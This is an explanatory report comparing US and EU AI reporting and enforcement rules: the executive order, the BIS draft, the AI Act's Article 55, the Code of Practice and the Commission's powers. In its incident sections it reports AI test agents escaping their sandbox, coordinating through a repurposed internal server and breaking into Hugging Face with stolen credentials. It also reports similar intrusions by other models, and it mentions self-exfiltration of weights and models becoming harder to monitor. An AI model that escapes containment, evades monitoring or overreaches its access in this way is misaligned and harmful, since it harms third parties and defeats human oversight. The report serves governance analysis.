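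Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories whose models have the same dangerous ability could reach opposite decisions. Signatories must justify their criteria to the AI Office, so the approach is more demanding than letting companies do as they like, but it is much less uniform than, say, a crash test with a fixed pass mark.

The safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's answers and giving access only to vetted users. They must withstand attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

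The Code also partly specifies what the Act means by "adequate" cybersecurity. A signatory must at least protect the model against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Insiders include the model itself, which might copy its own weights out of secure storage. The listed measures include encryption, background checks and an internal register of every device that stores the weights.

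The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption, so the Code's approach depends on reading "adequate" protection to mean very little protection for these models.

### The model report

A signatory gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest if it considers the company to be acting in good faith. The report must include:

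- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from external evaluators
- a description of the safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures

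The random samples let officials read some of the model's answers instead of relying on the company's summary, and the AI Office can ask for more. The report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, the same period BIS chose for its notices.

The company generally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update the report after a change that undermines its reasons for finding the risks acceptable. The other commitments concern responsibilities within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

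### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk, so a company that signed does not necessarily carry out the tests described above.

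The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, which help providers comply with Article 53. The transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, contains three measures on the documentation in Annexes XI and XII and comes with a form that providers can fill in.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories, but that does not show whether they refused or never applied.

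Providers that have not signed the Code must show compliance by other means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with those in the Code and explain how their measures satisfy the Act. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore likely to influence how the Commission judges even companies that rejected it.

A non-signatory can depart from the Code if it has a good argument for doing so. Meta, for example, could use different risk tiers or a different form of external review, as long as it still evaluated any model with systemic risk.

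### A model that helps novices make a biological weapon

Suppose an American company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to sell access to it in the United States and Europe. Before release, the company asks volunteers with no training in biology to complete harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen. Volunteers who use the model complete far more of the tasks than those who have only a search engine. The company concludes that the model would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

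While the order was in force, the company would have had to report this result to the government. Biological weapons were on the interim list, and the order defined red-teaming broadly enough to include a structured study of how people might misuse a model. The company would also have had to describe any measures it had taken in response, but it could have reported that it had taken none.

The company could then have released the model, because Section 4.2 did not require it to fix the problem, get permission or wait for an answer. Under the BIS draft, it might even have released the model before reporting the result, since the reporting deadlines depended on the calendar and on BIS's questions. For example, a company that got the result in late April and released the model in June might not have reported the result until July, unless BIS had asked sooner.

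The order therefore did not prohibit release. Other laws still applied, such as the federal ban on knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization to make biological weapons, but selling a chatbot to the public would probably not have violated that ban.

Under the AI Act, the company must document the test and mitigate the risk. Releasing the model with no safeguards against this danger would breach Article 55(1)(b). But the Act does not require a license for release, so the company can lawfully sell the model in the EU if its safeguards are good enough and it meets its other duties.

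The company might object that the Act did not yet apply when it ran the test, citing the exclusion for pre-release testing in Article 2(8), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Even if that is right, it would not help the company for long, because the duties certainly apply from the day of release, and the company could hardly evaluate the model and reduce the danger in a single day.

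If the company has signed the Code, it must compare the result with its own tiers for biological risk. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it might remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training data, retrain the model and add filters that block certain answers. It would then repeat the tests, including attempts to get past the filters, and arrange for external evaluators to do the same. If the remaining risk is acceptable, it can release the model and send the AI Office its report.

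The same model might be acceptable as an online service but not as a download. When customers use the model through the company's servers, the company can filter their requests and close suspicious accounts. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights.

### The incentive not to test

Requiring companies to report test results without requiring tests may encourage them not to look. A company that finds a dangerous ability has to tell the government, whereas a company that never runs the test has nothing to tell. A simple comparison of costs and benefits shows how this could work. A company will run a test if:

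b > c + p × r

Here b is the value of the test to the company, c is the cost of running it, p is the probability of a bad result and r is the harm to the company from reporting one. Without a reporting duty, the company runs the test whenever b is greater than c. The order added an expected harm of p × r, which is largest for models that the company already suspects are dangerous, the same models that officials most need to know about.

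The effect may have been small. A bad result carried no penalty and the report was confidential, so r was probably modest for most companies. Testing is also more valuable when a company suspects a problem, because finding it early could prevent a disaster or a scandal. The leading companies had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models for biological, cyber and other dangers before release. The objection is stronger for a newcomer that had made no such promise and was in a hurry to release its first large model.

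Because the survey answers were confidential, outsiders can't check whether any company tested less to avoid reporting.

A defender of the order could reply that the government learned a good deal while placing very little burden on companies. Much of the information, such as companies' training plans, the security of their weights and the location of their clusters, did not depend on tests. Reporting did not delay any release, and even the quarterly system would have taken each company only a few hundred hours a year. A missing test result could also be informative if BIS asked the company about it.

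The government was also developing ways to test models itself. Section 4.1 of the order directed the Department of Energy to build tools to evaluate whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. But section 4.2 did not give the government access to the models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let NIST's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release.

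The reply is convincing if the order was meant to find out who was building the largest models and how well they protected them. It is weaker if the order was meant to discover dangerous abilities before release, because an untested model could have them without anyone in the company or the government knowing. For that purpose, a duty to test is worth its much higher cost.

A European provider must test for dangers, but it still has some incentive not to test thoroughly, and it largely designs its own tests. The Code's rules on testers' skill, external evaluators and random samples make superficial testing easier to detect. But a signatory that can't appoint a qualified external evaluator may still release the model. It must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses the safety margin for that uncertainty itself.

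## Reporting serious incidents

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report test results but did not mention incidents, whereas the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A test result shows harm that a model could do, such as breaking into a dummy server set up by its testers, while an incident is harm that has happened, such as a break-in at another company's server. There are also near-misses, such as a model that gets out of its test environment and onto the open internet but damages nothing.

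### Incidents under the order and the BIS draft

Section 4.2 of the order covered training, weights and red-team results, so a company would not have had to report an attack in which criminals used its released model to shut down a hospital. The order provided for tracking incidents only in health care, where Section 8 required the Department of Health and Human Services to set up a program for recording clinical errors caused by AI. This put no duty on model developers.

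The BIS draft, published in the Federal Register, came closer because its list of question topics ended with a catch-all that included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". A model's intrusion into an American company's network would easily fit that description, so BIS could have asked every company in the scheme whether its models had done this.

But the company would not have had to volunteer the information. The draft required it to notify BIS of training runs and computing clusters above the thresholds, but not of incidents, and BIS would have sent its questions after receiving that notice. A company that had finished training its last large model would only have had to confirm each quarter that it had no new activity, even if that model was causing serious harm.

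The quarterly cycle was also slow. A company that discovered an incident the day after a deadline would have sent its next notice about three months later, then had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. Officials who read about an incident in a newspaper would have done better to send the company a separate demand under section 705 of the Defense Production Act than wait for the next notice.

### The duty in Article 55

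Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information, including possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

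- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious, irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose and a doctor prescribes it, the death can still be a serious incident. But the harm must have occurred, so even an alarming near-miss does not meet the definition. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that legislators defined a serious incident as a risk that has materialized, although the rest of the Act is mostly about harm that might happen.

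The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 places its duty on providers of models. This is awkward in practice because a hospital would use a product built on a model, so the product's supplier would probably hear about a death before the model's developer did. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55(1)(c).

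### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, but the ninth commitment of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines that do. Each deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
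| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines of two, ten and 15 days match those for high-risk systems in Article 73 of the Act. The Code adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list as a separate kind of harm.

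The initial report must give the incident's dates, the harm and the people it affected, and the chain of events that led to it. It must also identify the model and describe the evidence of its involvement. The company also states what it has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do.

An analysis of the root cause can follow later and should cover the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The company must also tell the AI Office about related patterns it has noticed, including near-misses, as background to a serious incident. It updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

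Signatories must also look for incidents, for example in police reports and the news, and help users and other companies report them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these commitments apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including before its release. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for the reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

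### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI had disabled the safeguards it uses in its commercial products and relied on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain the agents.

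The agents escaped through flaws in OpenAI's systems. They turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, where they shared technical information and coordinated their work. Once on the internet, they found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarizes these details from OpenAI's technical report.

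| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and download four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |
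| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigated the agents' behavior. They found that more than 1,000 agents had communicated on the message board and more than 700 had taken part in the attack, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. In September, Google announced that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

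### Whether the harm was serious enough

Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the intrusion does not seem to have disrupted critical infrastructure irreversibly. That leaves two categories in Article 3(49).

The stronger candidate is probably the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the definition does not require that the AI provider committed the breach. The intrusion affected customers in the EU, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents involving AI agents. But the published accounts mainly describe stolen credentials and source code, and this category is hard to apply if the agents reached no personal data.

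The incident may also count as serious harm to property. Hugging Face lost the secrecy of its code and had to investigate and repair its systems, which costs money. However, it still has the code, and the Act does not specify whether copying information harms property or how large a loss must be to count as serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also finds the law unclear on how serious an incident must be.

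Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), however, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report.

The duty to report is clearer under the Code. Running code on another company's servers with stolen credentials is a cyberattack, and it is hard to argue that one on this scale isn't serious. OpenAI signed the Code, so it had agreed to report such breaches within five days. A company that had not signed could argue that the attack caused none of the four harms in the Act.

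### Whether the Act covers a model under test

An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. The Act's critics therefore argue that the exclusion for pre-release testing in Article 2(8) applies. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

Four members of the European Parliament agree that the current rules do not apply to testing, and they consider this a dangerous gap. One of them is Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The Commission rejects their reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says that the law can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

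A Commission official gave journalists a narrower position, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but the Act doesn't explicitly contain one. Chapter V applies to providers that place models on the EU market, and a model can damage a company in Paris even if no one has supplied it there. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

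The Act's preamble gives the Commission's position some support. One recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Legislators probably wouldn't have mentioned development if they had meant the duty to cover only models in use. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it, and development can continue after a model's release.

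The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. OpenAI built a sandbox to keep the agents in, so it did not intend to run a trial outside the laboratory. To rely on this exception, the Commission would have to persuade a court that a laboratory test counts as a real-world test when its containment fails.

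OpenAI's case is easier for the Commission in one respect, because the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The company can't claim that it never placed Sol on the market, but it could still argue that it was testing a version without safeguards that it never released. The argument for applying Article 55 would be much weaker if the attack had involved only an internal model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

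### When the clock starts

OpenAI could have become aware of a reportable incident on several dates. Its staff knew on 26 May that models were reaching the internet, but for Hugging Face that was a near-miss. The models also began to find Hugging Face credentials around that time, although OpenAI considers this unrelated to the later attack. The attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI does not appear to have known about it until eight days later.

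If the reporting period began when OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, its initial report under the Code was due by 24 July. If it began when OpenAI first understood its models' involvement on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident in a public blog post on 21 July, but a blog post does not replace a report to the AI Office containing the information the Code requires.

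When a reporting deadline depends on when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time than one that monitors them closely. OpenAI admitted that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The Act's duty to keep track of incidents reduces this problem, since a company that doesn't look for incidents may breach it. But a regulator would have to show how soon a careful company would have noticed the incident.

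If the order and the BIS draft had been in force in July 2026, the American government would probably have waited longer. OpenAI detected the activity four days after the quarterly notice of 15 July. If BIS had responded to that notice with questions on 20 July and used the catch-all to ask about incidents, the answers would have been due on 19 August. If it had asked only after the next notice, on 15 October, the answers would have been due in mid-November, about four months after the attack.

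The order might have covered this event even without the catch-all, if the research model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations. Companies had to report red-team results on discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's agents were being tested on that ability, so their successful attack on a real company was arguably a test result. If a customer had been using a released model that carried out the same attack, it would not have been a test result, and section 4.2 would not have required a report.

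The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, by contrast, fits harm caused by a released model much better than harm caused by one that escapes from a test.

### What the companies told the Commission

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the incidents before they became public. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes one official as saying the companies would send more information and the Commission might follow up more formally.

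Benifei, however, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The officials were better placed to know, because companies report to the AI Office, not to members of Parliament. But the officials gave no dates and published no documents, so outsiders can't check how much the companies disclosed or when. Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and did not tell Parliament.

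In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no incident report. Failing to file one was a breach only if the incident was serious as the Act defines the term, and the Commission does not appear to have established that it was.

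The United States had no federal duty like the one in Article 55(1)(c) when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Two days later, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require incident reporting (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). In the same article, Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, warns that companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment.

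His warning is reasonable, but the RubyGems case shows the limits of relying on goodwill. A company knows about many incidents that nobody else can see, and an unclear definition of "serious" gives it a reason not to report them. Regulators could reduce the incentive to hide problems by punishing a late report more severely than the incident.

On 6 November 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, having earlier requested information from many AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, disclosed this to Portuguese journalists. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

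Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports. But she said the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If so, a company's reports will be incomplete even when it reports everything it knows, and a shorter deadline would not change that.

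The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarizes an article by the news outlet Rapporteur. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the companies' answers or found that either company breached its duty to report.

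## Who enforces the rules and with what powers

The Commission used the mildest of its formal powers under the AI Act when it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also test a company's model, make the company withdraw the model from the market, and fine the company. Under section 4.2 of the executive order, American officials could only demand information, and the fine for willfully refusing to give it was small.

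### BIS, NIST and the AI Safety Institute

BIS mainly administers export controls, deciding whether companies may send sensitive technology, such as advanced chips, to particular countries. Its industry surveys, which included the AI reports, are a smaller part of its work. BIS could read a company's answers and ask for more, but no agency could use section 4.2 to stop a release.

BIS had stronger powers outside the order. In January 2025 it published an export rule that required a license to send certain model weights to many countries. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It could have stopped a company from moving those weights abroad, but not from selling access to a chatbot at home. In May 2025, just before most of the rule would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

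NIST is a standards body and does not enforce rules. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST shortly after President Biden signed the order. The institute could test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies had agreed. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. If the testers had found a dangerous ability, they could have warned the company, but the company could still have released the model. The institute, which the department renamed in 2025, still depends on such agreements.

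So the agency that could legally demand information was not the one that tested models, and the testers could not demand access.

### The American penalty

A person who willfully fails to provide information required under section 705 of the Defense Production Act can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to one year, or both (50 U.S.C. § 4555(c)). BIS could not impose these penalties itself, so the Justice Department would have had to prosecute and prove that the failure was willful. A company that left out a test result because it misunderstood a question would probably have avoided them.

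The maximum fine for a company may have been higher than $10,000. The general federal law on fines, in section 3571 of title 18, allows up to $200,000 for an organization convicted of an offense of this class unless the law creating the offense expressly rules that out, which section 705 does not. A $200,000 fine would be about 0.14 percent of the $140 million that a training run of 10^26 operations might cost in chip time.

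A company would have worried more that an executive could go to prison or that a judge could hold the company in contempt. The judge could then fine it for each day of delay, and section 705 sets no maximum for those fines. Lying was also riskier than staying silent, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a separate crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

The government appears never to have used the section 705 penalty against an AI developer. BIS did not name the recipients of its January 2024 survey or publish their answers, so outsiders can't tell whether every company complied.

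### The AI Office and its informal dialogues

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the AI Office enforces Chapter V on the Commission's behalf, with what the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) calls "sole authority". National authorities can ask it to investigate a provider, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), but they can't fine the provider under Chapter V themselves.

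The AI Office is not an independent agency, so the commissioners who answer for its decisions also decide the EU's trade policy. This overlap is relevant to the doubts about political pressure discussed below.

The office prefers to start with conversations. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. It has held them since August 2025, when the duties began to apply, and may use its formal powers where they are not sufficient. Article 89, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, also lets the office monitor whether companies follow the codes of practice they have signed. (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.)

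### Information requests and model evaluations

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

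If a provider's answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the upper tier. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it.

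*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is running. This can include every level of access that the company's own employees have.

The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. A company that could see the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or prepare a defense before the testing ended. American officials, by contrast, had to rely on the company's account of its own tests.

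The Commission may struggle to find independent experts. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or any other provider, in the past 12 months. Few organizations can test the most advanced models, and several learned to do this by working with the companies that build them. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude these organizations. The provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

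### Changing, restricting or withdrawing a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures that the Commission may request from a provider:

- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty to appoint a representative
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
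- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

The word "request" makes these measures sound optional, but the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply with one.

The first item on Article 93's list omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a company protected its weights so badly that it breached Article 55, but the Commission had not yet evaluated the model, the Commission could fine the company and might be able to restrict the model. However, Article 93 does not clearly let the Commission order better security until an evaluation has raised serious concern. Withdrawal, the most drastic measure, has no such condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the general EU principle of proportionality would also require the Commission to show that a milder measure would not be enough.

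Withdrawal does little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded, since the company can't delete their copies.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the provider's commitments binding and close the proceedings. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has breached the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before the company has responded to it.

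A company might challenge that power in court. The AI Act itself does not mention interim measures against model providers, and it authorized the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards. The company could argue that a power to block a model is too important to count as a detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. No court has yet ruled on this.

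### Fines and review by the Court of Justice

The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act's rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can also fine a provider for refusing access for an evaluation or failing to take a measure requested under Article 93, and for ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, even if the provider's model is safe.

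The maximum depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, T:

maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million. Below that turnover, the maximum fine is the fixed €15 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
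| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The fixed sum is harsh on small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of that. The Act's general article on penalties, Article 99, gives small and medium-sized companies the lower of its two maximums, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made in a code of practice.

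For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum European fine is more than 100,000 times the $10,000 in the Defense Production Act, and about 6,000 times the $200,000 that the general law on fines may have allowed. The European fine is also easier to impose, because negligence is enough and the Commission doesn't need a criminal conviction. But the Defense Production Act, unlike Article 101, allows prison sentences, so an American executive who expected the company to pay any fine might still have taken the Act seriously.

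US courts could also put more pressure on a company that kept refusing by fining it daily for contempt. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it doesn't explicitly empower the Commission to impose one, and it sets no maximum.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The company can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see more of the file if they agree not to share it with their client. For other measures, Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance, including at least ten working days to be heard unless the matter is too urgent.

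A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's courts, where the General Court would normally hear the case first. The AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine as well as check whether the Commission acted lawfully. A challenge therefore carries some risk of a higher fine.

These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They also set a five-year limitation period for fines. The Commission can therefore hold off on fining a company in the first months of enforcement and still fine it later for the same breach.

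### Alerts from scientists and complaints from customers

If the scientific panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert. A simple majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 of the 60 experts must agree if the panel is full. The alert must give the facts and the reasons for the panel's suspicion.

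The scientific panel can't make the Commission act. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, once it has informed the AI Board. But an alert would be hard to ignore, since the Commission would have to explain to member states why it had done nothing about a warning from its own experts. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on the panel's behalf. No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026.

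Companies that build products on another company's model have a right to complain to the European Commission about the model's provider. For example, a small firm that makes a teaching app might complain that the model's developer has not given it the information required by Article 53. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the firm must identify itself, give reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the firm can give its views before the Commission closes them.

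Small firms may be reluctant to use this right because they depend on the supplier they would be accusing. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a supplier could sometimes guess from the details who had complained. Employees of a model provider have a safer option in the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower tool. Section 4.2 of the order created neither a complaints procedure nor a channel for whistleblowers.

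### The first requests, in August 2026

About three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, one of the two groups of requests concerned the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, has confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

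The second group of requests, about copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office could identify these companies without inspecting any models, because the summary has to be public.

Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. A Commission spokesman gave the same figure for all the requests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Both reports could be right if only a few companies received questions about safety alone. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

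The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak's article of 26 August already described the requests as sent. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had first used its powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published the following weekend.

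It is also somewhat unclear whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. Mondaq explains that the AI Act makes a similar distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75.

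But the rules on models do not make this distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request". The August requests were therefore binding if the Commission sent them under Article 91, whatever their title. A company fined for not answering might get a lower fine by arguing that the title had misled it, but the Act would still have required it to answer.

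### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, as Bot Mutiny reports, citing the broadcaster Euronews. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It sent the two companies further questions in November.

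As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any formal model evaluation, Article 93 order or Article 101 fine. Some enforcement could be happening in private, since the Commission doesn't have to publish every step, but the withdrawal of a major model from the European market would be difficult to hide.

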